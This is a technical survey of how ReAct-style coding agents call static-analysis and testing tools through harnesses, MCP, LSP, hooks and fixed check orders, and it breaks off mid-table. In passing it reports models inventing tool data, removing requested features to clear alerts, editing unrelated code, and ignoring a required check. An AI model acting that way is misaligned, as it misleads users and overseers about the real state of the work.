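# Static Analysis and Testing Tools for Language-Model Agents: How ReAct Agents Call Them and When They Should

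## How does a ReAct agent call a linter, a type checker or a test?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to change software. It opens files, edits them, runs commands and reads their output. It can also run the tools that programmers have long used to check their code. Linters, type checkers and security scanners perform static analysis, which examines code without running it. Testing runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. A language model alone can only predict what code will do. These tools give it firmer evidence, but they take time to run and add to the text it has to read.

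Most coding agents call their tools in a loop known as ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a thought, takes an action such as running a linter, reads the output, and repeats these steps until it ends the task.

### The loop and its notation

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from a general picture of an agent in an environment. At each step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ out of a set A of possible actions. Everything up to that point makes up the context:

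cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The language model acts as the policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action aₜ in the context cₜ. For a coding agent, the first observation o₁ would be the task description, the action set A would contain commands such as "replace this line" or "run the type checker", and later observations would be the output of those commands. An alert (one finding of a static analyser, tied to a line and a rule) can influence the next edit only if it enters the context.

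ReAct adds one thing to this picture. It enlarges the set of actions to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language, that is, any text at all. An action âₜ from L is a thought. It does nothing to the environment, so no observation comes back, and its only effect is to lengthen the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The argument for writing thoughts is that choosing the right action from a long context can take a lot of computation, and a thought records an intermediate result that the next step can use. Yao and colleagues list several uses for thoughts, including splitting a goal into parts, picking out what matters in an observation, tracking progress, and changing a plan when something unexpected happens. Picking out what matters is perhaps the most useful for an agent reading two hundred lines of test output.

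Because the language space L is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts help. The 2022 experiments therefore used Google's PaLM-540B, a model already trained on language, and left its weights unchanged. The prompt included one to six solved examples with the thoughts written in. The model wrote a thought before every action in question-answering tasks, but decided when to write one in tasks that required many actions.

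### What the harness does

A model can only produce text, so a separate program, called the harness, has to run the linter. The harness provides the tools, executes the model's calls, returns the results and enforces limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

In early versions of ReAct, the whole exchange was plain text. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes how the model wrote a rationale followed by the name and arguments of an action, and the harness had to extract the action from the text. This format is still in use. For example, *DeReAct* (2026) instructs its agents to answer with exactly one thought and one action each time, on software-repair tasks among others. The format is vulnerable to parsing failures, since a misspelt command or a stray sentence can leave the harness with nothing to run.

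In June 2023 OpenAI trained the format into its models. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a task needs a function and to answer with arguments in JSON, a structured data format. The programmer Willison (2023) remarked the same day that this was in effect the ReAct pattern, with models fine-tuned to execute it. Some developers have since trained models to write the thoughts as well. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), on the models of the Chinese company MiniMax, describes "interleaved thinking", which is the same loop as ReAct's from 2022. The model alternates reasoning rₜ and action aₜ, receives an observation oₜ after each action, and carries the full history forward.

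Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for the Claude models, sets out the cycle as a developer would program it today:

1. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a schema that fixes what inputs it accepts.
2. The model answers with a request that contains an identifier, the name of a tool and its inputs. For a linter this might be the tool `bash` with the input `ruff check stats.py`.
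3. The harness runs the command and wraps the output in a result that carries the same identifier.
4. The harness sends back the whole conversation with the result at the end, and repeats the cycle for as long as the model keeps requesting tools.

The model receives a tool's schema and output but not its implementation. A harness can also run a check without a request from the model, for example after every edit, and add the output to the context.

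Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that the harness can mark a tool result as an error. This flag is for a tool that malfunctioned. It does not apply to a failing test, because the test runner worked correctly and found a problem in the code. If the harness uses the same flag for both, the flag doesn't indicate whether the model should repair the code or the installation.

The observation also needs to come from the tool itself, because an invented test log looks much like a real one. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) ran eight models in ReAct loops. On a test of calling tools with the right parameters, GPT-4o scored 89.19% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.22%. Zhou and colleagues suspect from the outputs that DeepSeek-R1 tended to make up data when no live result was available.

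### What each kind of tool can detect

A linter parses a file and checks its structure against a list of rules. It catches syntax errors, undefined or unused names, suspicious constructions and style violations. It runs fast, but its rules don't cover what the program is meant to do, so cleanly written code that computes the wrong result will pass.

Type checkers follow values from one function into another. They find a call with too few arguments, a function declared to return a number that sometimes returns text, or a value that may be `None` (Python's marker for a missing value) where the code needs a list. They miss mistakes that leave the types consistent, such as adding two numbers where the code should subtract them. Declaring types is optional in Python, and a type checker has little information to check against if the programmer declared none.

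A security scanner looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as passwords in the source code, calls to unsafe functions, and untrusted input that reaches a database query unfiltered. Some of its alerts will flag paths that no attacker can use. It misses most flaws in the program's own logic, such as a failure to check who may delete an account, because no general rule describes them.

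A test runner executes the tests and reports passes, failures and error traces. Because it runs the code, a failure is solid evidence that the code and the test disagree, though the mistake may be in the test. Its results don't cover inputs that no test uses.

A test generator, which may be a conventional program that tries many inputs or a language model, writes new tests. New inputs alone can expose a crash. Exposing a wrong answer is harder because the generator also needs the right answer to compare it with. If the generator copies the expected value from what the code currently returns, and that value is wrong, the test will pass while the bug remains and fail once it is fixed.

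### A worked trace

Take a small invented file, `stats.py`:

```python
import math

def average(values: list[float]) -> float:
    return sum(values) / len(values)

def describe(readings: list[float] | None) -> str:
    return f"mean: {average(readings)}"
```

A user asks an agent to clean up the file and make its two tests pass. One expects `average([2, 4])` to return 3.0, and the other expects `average([])` to return 0.0.

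| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Begin with the cheapest check. | Run the linter | Line 1: `math` imported but unused |
| 2 | Nothing in the file needs this import. | Delete the import and the blank line under it | File saved |
| 3 | Now see whether the two functions fit together. | Run the type checker | Line 5: argument to `average` may be `None`; expected `list[float]` |
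| 4 | `describe` accepts `None` and passes it straight on. It should return early. | Add to `describe`: if `readings` is `None`, return "no readings" | File saved |
| 5 | The types should agree now. Does the code run? | Run the type checker and the tests | No alerts. `[2, 4]` passes. `[]` fails: `ZeroDivisionError`, line 2 |
| 6 | An empty list has length 0, and the test expects 0.0. | Make `average` return 0.0 when `values` is empty | File saved |
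| 7 | The last edit could have broken something else. | Run the linter, the type checker and the tests | No alerts; both tests pass |
| 8 | Nothing is left to repair. | End the task | None |

Neither static tool caught the crash on the empty list. The type `list[float]` includes empty lists, so `average([])` passes the type checker, and ordinary linters have no rule about the length of a list. Some heavier static analysers check whether a divisor can be zero, but they usually raise more false alarms.

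Neither test calls `describe`, so an agent that ran only the tests would have missed the `None` problem. The division by zero came to light only because somebody had written a test for an empty list. That test also specifies the correct behaviour. Returning 0.0 and raising a clear error (as Python's `statistics.mean` does) are both reasonable, and nothing in `stats.py` favours either.

### Several agents, and a benchmark

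One agent made every call in this trace, but a multi-agent system divides such work among several. *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Software Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 106 papers, describes systems in which each agent has its own role and expertise, and the agents exchange messages during the task. They may cooperate by dividing the job, or they may work on the same problem and argue against one another's answers. For example, one agent could write `average` while another writes its tests. Each can run its own ReAct loop with its own context, so an alert that one agent has read reaches the others only if it is passed on.

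Researchers have mostly used SWE-bench to measure whether these tools help. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drew 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems as "issues". The agent gets the text of an issue and the code from before the repair, and has to produce a patch. Tests from the human repair serve as the oracle, the check that decides whether the patch is correct. At least one of them fails on the old code and must pass on the new, and a median of 51 more check that everything else still works. The share of tasks that pass is the resolve rate. The agent can't see these tests, but it can run the project's existing tests or write its own. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% without a loop, receiving a selection of files and writing its patch in one go. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified,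 a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had screened, and by February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting the score. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the repairs from memory. One hidden test imports a function whose name the issue never mentions, and no linter, type checker or visible test could have led an agent to that name. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then retracted the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Scores on these benchmarks are still somewhat useful for comparing two versions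 of one agent, since both face the same faulty tests.

### What ReAct gained, and what the gain came from

ReAct was first tested on tasks unrelated to code. Yao and colleagues compared it with Act, a version that uses the same examples with the thoughts removed. With a simple Wikipedia search as the tool, the thoughts raised scores only slightly, from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several articles to answer, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on Fever, a fact-checking test. A model that reasoned without any tool did slightly better than either on HotpotQA, at 29.4%. The gains were larger on tasks with many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best Act prompt. In WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time and Act 30%.

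Yao and colleagues attributed ReAct's performance to the reasoning between actions. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested that explanation on ALFWorld by changing only the two solved examples in the prompt. In one variation, they put all the thoughts at the start of each example, so that reasoning and acting no longer alternated. In another, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that carried no information about the task. They also tried examples of a different chore from the one the model had to do. The table gives the percentage of games each model won.

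| Model | Original prompt | Thoughts all at the start | Placebo thoughts | One example of another chore | Both examples of another chore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 6.6 |

The last column shows that every model almost stopped winning without an example of the right chore, even though the chores share most of their actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were copying a pattern from a similar example, and that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the content of the thoughts explains the success. The results for the three GPT models fit this conclusion well. Claude 3 Opus fits it less well, since it lost nearly half of its wins with placebo thoughts. GPT-4 and Claude also played only 60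 games per variation, so a gap of seven points between two of their scores is a difference of four games. The dependence on examples is not unique to ReAct. When GPT-3.5-Turbo had all its thoughts at the start, its success rate still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% once both examples showed another chore.

The collapse in the last column has no direct counterpart in a coding agent of 2026, because a model with built-in tool calling usually gets schemas and a task but no solved examples. Results in the 2022 paper already suggested that training changes how well ReAct works. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on the two smaller PaLM models, but after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories (complete records of thoughts, actions and observations) it was the best. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one game and only prompted models.

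The doubt about the thoughts themselves carries over better. MiniMax (2025) compared its M2 model with and without the thoughts from earlier turns in the context. Keeping them raised the score from 64 to 87 on Tau², another agent benchmark, but only from 67.2 to 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of eleven tasks out of 500. The company's 2026 report counts software engineering among the areas with particularly large gains, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Both versions of M2 could still think before each new action, so the comparison measures only the benefit of keeping old thoughts, not that of alternating thoughts with actions.

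*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) suggests a possible reason for the small gain on code. In one experiment, deleting all past reasoning cut an agent's score from 0.87 to 0.67, but keeping only the latest piece did not lower it. Once the agent had written its code to disk, clearing the reasoning left the score unchanged, although the agent then produced about two and a half times as much new reasoning. A coding agent keeps much of its progress in files, and it can run the type checker again to recover an alert that has dropped out of the context.

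Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, reach a view close to Verma's by a different method. They removed the later thoughts from successful trajectories and checked whether the model would still choose the same actions. It often did, and one earlier thought was sometimes enough for several turns. They then trained a model to think only where a thought made a difference. Compared with standard training, it used between 32% and 80% fewer reasoning tokens on four benchmarks, at about the same success rate. None of the four benchmarks is about repairing code, but a trained agent doesn't seem to need a thought before every action, which agrees with Yao and colleagues' use of sparse thoughts in ALFWorld.

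The familiar patterns that an agent depends on may now come from its training data rather than its prompt. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use particular schemas for the shell and the text editor. It advises developers to use those schemas because Claude calls them more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. By that logic, an agent should call a linter more reliably from the ordinary shell than through an interface that the model was not trained on.

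## How are the tools connected, and who decides when they run?

A harness can connect a model to the same type checker in several ways, and the connection determines what the model can send to the tool and what it gets back. The trigger, the rule or decision that causes the tool to run, is a separate choice.

### Four ways to expose a tool

The simplest connection is a plain shell, which lets the model run any installed command without further programming. However, these commands are meant for people, and they can print very long output or none at all. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled to edit files from a shell, because commands such as `sed` make it awkward to change several lines and print no confirmation.

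SWE-agent, the agent in the paper of the same name, used dedicated commands instead of only the shell. These are small programs for searching, viewing and editing files, with few options and a fixed output format. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% with these commands and 11.0% with only the shell. The gap may well be smaller today, since developers now train models on particular shell and editor tools.

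The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection, so that one tool can serve many harnesses. A server offers the tools, and a client inside the harness exchanges messages with it in JSON-RPC, a format for calling functions in another program. As the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies, the client first sends `tools/list` and receives each tool's name, description and input schema, which the harness can pass to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call`. For a linter, the request could look like this, leaving out some required metadata about versions:

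```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "run_linter",
            "arguments": {"path": "stats.py"}}}
```

The server runs the linter and replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Line 1: math imported but unused"}],
            "isError": false}}
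```

`isError` is false because the linter ran successfully. If the request contained an invalid path, the server would set `isError` to true and explain the problem in the text, and the harness should pass the error to the model so that it can try again. Calling a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error instead, which a model is less likely to be able to fix.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions (*Key Changes*, 2026). A server that has prepared a test database, for example, can no longer use the connection to keep track of it. Instead, the server returns an identifier, which the model has to include in later calls.

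The Language Server Protocol (LSP) also uses JSON-RPC, but Microsoft created it for code editors. Before LSP, as *LSPRAG* (2025) recounts, each editor needed its own plug-in for each programming language. A language server analyses a project and answers an editor's questions about it. It can send diagnostics (the errors and warnings in a file), definitions (where the code defines a name) and references (where the code uses it). This request asks for every use of `average` in the original `stats.py` from the worked trace:

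```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "textDocument/references",
 "params": {"textDocument": {"uri": "file:///project/stats.py"},
            "position": {"line": 2, "character": 4},
            "context": {"includeDeclaration": false}}}
```

LSP counts lines from zero, so the position is the name `average` on the third line. The reply gives the location of the one call, on the seventh:

```json
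{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": [{"uri": "file:///project/stats.py",
             "range": {"start": {"line": 6, "character": 20},
                       "end": {"line": 6, "character": 27}}}]}
```

A model rarely writes LSP messages itself. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that starts a language server for each programming language when it first needs one, and translates calls to six simpler tools into LSP messages. *ReCodeAgent* (2026), a multi-agent system that translates software between programming languages, gives its agents diagnostics, references and a command that renames a symbol throughout a project. Developers can also combine MCP with LSP by writing an MCP server that forwards requests to a language server.

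LSP is more precise than text search, but it isn't always more useful. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call of certain functions. About 24% of the calls it listed with text search were false, compared with none with LSP. It missed about a third of the true calls with either tool. When Xu asked for renames across several files, the model succeeded every time with text search and 67% of the time with LSP. One LSP rename failed because the old name also appeared in a comment, which a language server does not count as a reference. Xu tested only six renames in one small library, so the percentages are rough.

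Xu also ran into a problem that could affect any harness built on LSP. The server of the type checker Pyright initially returned only one of a function's fourteen references, without indicating that the list was incomplete. It returned the rest only after the harness had opened every source file, which took about 15 seconds.

### Five triggers

None of these connections determines who starts the tool. MCP's designers intended its tools to be "model-controlled", but the protocol allows other arrangements, such as a harness sending `tools/call` on its own. There are five main possibilities.

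| Trigger | What happens | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| During generation | The harness checks code while the model is still writing it | Later lines don't build on a mistake | Few tools can judge half-written code |
| After every edit | The harness runs a check whenever a file changes | The model can't forget the check, and the latest edit is the likely cause of a new alert | Some changes have to pass through a broken state |
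| On demand | The model calls the tool in its ReAct loop | The model can fit the check to the task | The model may call it too rarely or too often |
| Before submission | The harness checks the finished patch and can refuse it | One run covers everything, so a slow test suite is affordable | Mistakes have had time to pile up |
| Supervisor | Another agent or model decides | It can judge whether a check is worthwhile, and the working agent needn't | It costs extra computation and can be wrong too |

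Checking during generation requires a harness that can interrupt the model, and some systems then roll the code back to the last point where it was sound. The other four triggers work with any model that runs in a ReAct loop.

The speed of a tool limits which triggers suit it. *Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development* (Into, 2026) describes tests as thorough but slow and linting as fast but shallow. Type checking falls in between, deep enough to catch semantic errors and fast enough to run on every edit. Into works at Meta, which makes a type checker, but the ordering seems right for most Python projects.

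### SWE-agent's check after every edit

SWE-agent is the standard early example of the second trigger. Its `edit` command takes a first line, a last line and the replacement text. After each edit, the harness runs the linter flake8 on the open file with only eight error codes enabled, covering syntax errors, bad indentation, undefined names, duplicate arguments and unreadable files. If flake8 prints nothing, the harness keeps the edit and returns the updated code to the model. If it prints anything, the harness undoes the edit and prompts the model to try again.

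After a rejected edit, the model receives the errors, the code as the edit would have left it, and the current code. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out each part. Without the errors, the model could misdiagnose its mistake. Without the rejected version, it repeated the same edit more often. Without the current code, it had to look several turns back to find it, and it sometimes wrote its next edit against the rejected version.

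In the ablation on SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% of tasks with the linter, 15.0% with the same `edit` command but no linter, and 10.3% with no `edit` command. The linter added nine resolved tasks out of 300, some of which could be due to chance. A real effect is plausible, though, because failed edits were common and made later success less likely. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of trajectories contained at least one failed edit, and the chance of eventually making an edit successfully fell from 90.5% to 57.2% after a first failed try. Models of 2026 make fewer such mistakes, so the same linter would probably help less today.

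The design has two weaknesses. Because flake8 checks the whole file, one undefined name already in the file would lead the harness to reject every edit that didn't also remove it. The check also forces some edits into a particular order. To drop an argument from a function, the model has to delete its uses in the body first or change everything in one edit, because removing the argument first would leave those uses undefined. A harness could avoid both problems by showing the alert and keeping the edit, but this would leave broken code on disk for a while.

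Pyrefly's *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a talk by the team behind Meta's Python type checker, supports frequent checks for more recent models. The team compared agents with and without a type checker on SWE-bench Verified and on an internal Meta benchmark, and varied when the results arrived. Checks after every edit worked best, provided the results came in a separate message and weren't added to the confirmation that the edit had succeeded. When the only check came at the end, the models never went back to fix anything. The talk gives no scores for the different timings, so it isn't clear how much the timing matters.

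### LLMLOOP's fixed order

A harness with several tools also needs an order for running them. *LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Java that always works through the same five loops. In each loop, a tool's findings go back to the model until none remain or the system reaches its limit on attempts, which was five in the experiment.

1. The compiler reports the type and location of each error.
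2. The tests supplied with the task run, and the model receives the failures with their error traces.
3. PMD, a static analyser with more than 400 rules, reports flaws such as unused variables and empty error handlers.
4. The model or EvoSuite, a conventional test generator, writes new tests. If the model's own tests fail, it may change the code, the tests or both.
5. A mutation tool plants small errors in the code and reports those that no test caught, so that the model can strengthen the tests.

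The compilation loop reruns after every code change because the later tools need code that compiles. This design combines a check after every edit with a fixed sequence of gates.

Ravi and colleagues tested LLMLOOP with GPT-4o-mini on 164 short programming problems, ten times each. The average share solved rose from 71.65% without any loop to 76.40% after compilation, 79.51% after the supplied tests, 79.57% after static analysis, and 80.85% after the system had generated and improved its own tests.

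Static analysis added almost nothing, partly because PMD examined code that had already been through the compiler and the supplied tests. Fixing the kind of problem PMD finds, such as an unused variable, also doesn't help code pass the hidden tests. Because the ablation adds tools one stage at a time, it measures what each tool adds to the ones before it, not what it could do alone. EvoSuite's tests had no real effect on correctness either, because EvoSuite copies their expected values from the code's current output.

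A fixed order is predictable and doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but a trivial problem goes through the same checks as a hard one. Ravi and colleagues report that a full run often takes several minutes, and they suggest prioritising the feedback most likely to improve the code.

### Hooks and instruction files

Current coding products let users specify when tools should run. One way is an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or `AGENTS.md` in several others. The harness loads this file into the model's context. A user might include an instruction to run the type checker before finishing, but the model still decides whether to follow it.

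A hook doesn't depend on the model. It is a command or other action that the harness starts at a fixed event. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents more than thirty events for Claude Code, of which three matter most here:

- `PreToolUse` fires before a tool call and can block it.
- `PostToolUse` fires after a call has succeeded. With a filter for the tools `Edit` and `Write`, it can run a linter after every change.
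- `Stop` fires when Claude finishes responding, which makes it suitable as a gate.

The harness sends the hook a JSON description of the event, including the tool's name and inputs, and the hook can return a decision. For example, a `PreToolUse` hook could detect that the model is about to run `git push`, check whether the tests have passed, and return "deny" with a reason. Claude Code would then block the command and show the model the reason. A "block" decision at `PostToolUse` only gives Claude feedback, because the tool has already run, so a faulty edit stays in the file unless somebody undoes it. SWE-agent's linter was stricter and discarded edits that introduced syntax errors.

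Hooks in the settings files also run when a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) calls a tool, and administrators can enforce them across an organisation. Language servers can also trigger checks. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to configure Claude Code with a Python type checker* recommends a language-server plug-in that shows type errors in the conversation as Claude edits.

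A model may not run a tool even when emphatically instructed to. Pyrefly's setup guide describes trying a skill file, a short description of a tool that the model reads to decide when to use it. The file called the type checker mandatory before completing any task that modified Python files, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not run it. The guide recommends combining a skill with a directive in `AGENTS.md`, and adding a `Stop` hook if the model remains unreliable. The hook runs `pyrefly check` and returns any errors with an exit code that blocks Claude Code from finishing.

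This advice conflicts slightly with the same team's finding that a check at the end comes too late. The two may differ because a hook can keep the agent working, whereas an ordinary report leaves it free to stop. Running the type checker after every edit and again at the gate would satisfy both.

Models show some judgement about when to use optional tools. When Xu offered both text search and LSP, three Claude models used LSP for at most 6% of their searches on tasks where the issue usually named the relevant code. They used it for 45% to 57% of their searches on tasks that asked for every caller of a function, where LSP is more precise. However, Opus 4.8's answers on those tasks were no more accurate than with text search alone.

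A hook can also hand the decision to a supervisor agent. Pyrefly's guide includes a `Stop` hook that starts a second agent, which runs the type checker, reads the output and reports whether the first agent may finish. Unlike a script that checks only the exit code, a second agent can recognise that an alert is unrelated to the task. Researchers have also trained supervisors to make such decisions.

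### What the model reads back

The same check can help or hinder depending on the text the harness returns. In SWE-agent's ablations, GPT-4 Turbo was sensitive to the length of that text. The file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time, and the resolve rate fell from 18.0% to 14.3% with 30 lines and to 12.7% with the whole file. The harness also reduced all but the last five observations to one line each, and keeping the full history lowered the rate from 18.0% to 15.0%. If a search found more than 50 results, the harness returned none of them and suggested a more specific search. Models can now handle much longer contexts, so these limits are probably out of date, but every extra line still uses tokens.

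Where the harness cuts tool output matters as well as how much it cuts. Python prints the error message at the end of an error trace, so a harness that keeps only the first twenty lines of a long trace can remove the line the model needs.

A longer tool reply sometimes reduces total token use. In Xu's rename experiment, the language server at first returned only the locations of references, and the agent kept opening files to see the code there. When the server also returned two lines of code on each side of every reference, file reads per task fell from 15.2 to 3.2, token use fell by 19%, and the success rate rose from 67% to 83%. An alert that quotes the line it flags should help an agent in the same way.

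An empty reply from a tool could mean that the code is clean or that the tool never ran. SWE-agent replaced empty output with a sentence confirming that the command had succeeded. The Pyrefly team found that an explicit count of zero errors kept agents on task, and that consistent feedback stopped them from rechecking their work after each edit.

Errors that predate the agent's changes are harder to deal with. Many Python projects declare few types, and a type checker may raise hundreds of such alerts in them. In these projects, Pyrefly's agents turned to repairing imports and function signatures in neighbouring code, and the type checker had no meaningful effect on their success rate. In well-typed code, their success rate rose from about 80% to 84% with the type checker. Claude fixed whatever errors it was shown, relevant or not, while GPT Codex tended to leave them alone unless the harness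 required fixes.

One remedy is to return only new alerts. Graylint, a wrapper for Python linters and type checkers, can compare the current code with the last commit or another chosen version and show only the violations introduced since. Matching alerts by line number isn't enough, because one inserted line moves every alert below it. For an agent, the harness should compare the current code with the code as it was before the task began. If it compared each edit only with the previous one, it would treat a mistake from three edits ago as old and hide it. A filter can also hide alerts the agent needs, for example when the user has asked it to fix one of the old errors.

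### Calls that cannot work

Some tool calls fail because they assume something false about the project. Sweep's *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization* reports that about 13% of its coding assistant's text-replacement edits failed in production, compared with under 1% of calls to read or search files. In 77% of those failed edits, the text the model tried to replace was not in the file.

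Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied such calls in 4,398 SWE-agent trajectories and built a tool that catches them before they run. They define them through preconditions. Let s be the state of the project and its environment, a the call that the model proposes, and φ(a) the set of conditions that the call takes for granted. A probe ψ(p, s) tests whether condition p holds in state s. The false assumptions are then

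H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

and the call is invalid if this set contains anything.

By this definition, 9,595 of 120,801 calls were invalid, or about 8%. Invalid calls occurred in 46.6% of the failed trajectories and 32.3% of the successful ones. About 43% involved a wrong file, path or working directory, and 42% a Python module or name that didn't exist. Most of the rest broke the rules for a tool's inputs. Recovering from an invalid command typically took an agent three more steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the command.

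StateMirror sits in the harness, between the model's request and its execution, and uses no language model. It works in four stages:

1. It converts the call into a standard form. If the call runs a Python script, StateMirror reads the script too.
2. It extracts the conditions that the call depends on. The line `from dvc import DVC`, for instance, requires a package `dvc` and a name `DVC` inside it.
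3. It tests each condition by reading the project, without running or changing anything. In this example, it finds the package but not the name.
4. It returns a warning that identifies the false condition. In its blocking mode, it also stops the call and asks the model for another.

If StateMirror can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through. It also allows some calls that will fail, because a failure can be informative. A test that breaks on a missing dependency may reveal the bug the agent is looking for, so StateMirror blocks a test command only if the test or the test runner doesn't exist. In one run on the web framework Django, it stopped the agent from running tests at an invented path. The agent then found the project's real test runner and resolved the issue.

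StateMirror caught 72% of the invalid calls in a set of 2,508 calls labelled by human experts, and 94% of its warnings were correct. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, while the language models that Shan and colleagues tried as judges took at least 14 seconds and were less accurate. An ordinary linter caught only 35 of the 1,401 invalid calls. It can flag an undefined name in a script, but it doesn't check whether an imported module exists in the project.

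To measure how much time and how many tokens blocking saves, Shan and colleagues took 79 runs in which StateMirror had found an invalid call, replayed each up to that point, and let the agent continue with blocking switched on. Average time fell by 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use fell by 11.8%. The agent resolved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking.

These savings apply only to runs with an invalid call, and the 79 came from a pool of 475. If the other runs used about as many tokens, the saving across all 475 would be roughly 2%. Invalid calls may also be getting rarer. In a separate live test with SWE-agent, StateMirror issued warnings on 50 of 3,829 calls, or 1.3%, and 46 of the flagged calls failed immediately. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 8% in the older trajectories, because most of those came from failed runs and StateMirror misses some invalid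 calls. A 2% saving is still worth having, because the check takes milliseconds and uses no tokens of its own.

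## Does feedback from static analysis improve the code?

When a harness gives a language model an analyser's alerts and asks for a revision, the next version usually has far fewer alerts. But the program may be no better, because the model can clear an alert by removing something the user asked for, and many flaws never raise an alert.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether static analysis feedback improves code, in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. They scored programs with security checks independent of the analyser guiding the model, and found a clear benefit for only one of three models, on one of three benchmarks.

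### Interrupting a model as it writes

Lunghi and colleagues proposed two strategies, Comment and Steering, that check code during generation. Both use Semgrep, a security scanner that matches code against a list of patterns. The harness runs Semgrep each time the model completes a line, provided the code so far is valid Python. If Semgrep raises an alert, the harness stops the model, deletes the flagged code, adds the alert to the context and lets the model continue.

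Suppose the task is to write a calculator and the model writes `result = eval(text)`. Python's `eval` runs any code it receives, so a user could type a command instead of a sum.

With Comment, the prompt instructs the model to begin each block with a comment about what comes next, such as "We will now evaluate the expression". When Semgrep flags a line, the harness deletes everything after the last of these comments above that line. It then inserts a second comment that begins "I will avoid this issue" and includes Semgrep's message, and the model continues from there.

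With Steering, the harness deletes the flagged line and anything after it. It appends the alert to the user's message, along with a recommendation that GPT-5.2 wrote for that rule before the experiments. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert comes back in the next round, the harness deletes the whole program and starts again, because an early decision, such as which package to import, may keep leading the model to the same line. If the alert is still there after five rollbacks, the model finishes the code with the analyser switched off.

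Lunghi and colleagues compared these strategies with three older methods that revise a finished program, and with a baseline without guidance. FDSP gives the model a report from Bandit, another Python security scanner, and has it propose and apply fixes until Bandit reports no issues. PromSec rewrites the prompt and uses Bandit only to score the result. Self-Refine has the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser, which makes it a useful control.

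They chose the benchmarks to vary how well the alerts match real problems:

| Benchmark | Python tasks | Alerts | Security oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 73 | Scanners flag most solutions, by design | A language model acting as judge |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Scanners rarely flag anything | Security tests |
| BaxBench | 84 web applications | The most frequent alert contradicts the task | Real attacks on the running application |

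The judge is the weakest of these oracles. It was about as reliable as a human, but humans often disagree about whether a program is secure. Two experienced engineers labelled 50 RiskyPy programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 66% of them. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% and with the other on 72%.

### What the guidance gained and cost

The three models were Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Only DeepSeek made clear gains, and only on RiskyPy. The table shows the percentage of its programs that worked, were secure, and were both. The last two columns show output tokens and running time as multiples of the baseline.

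| Method | Works and secure | Works | Secure | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5 | 96.3 | 54.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 45.7 | 81.3 | 60.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
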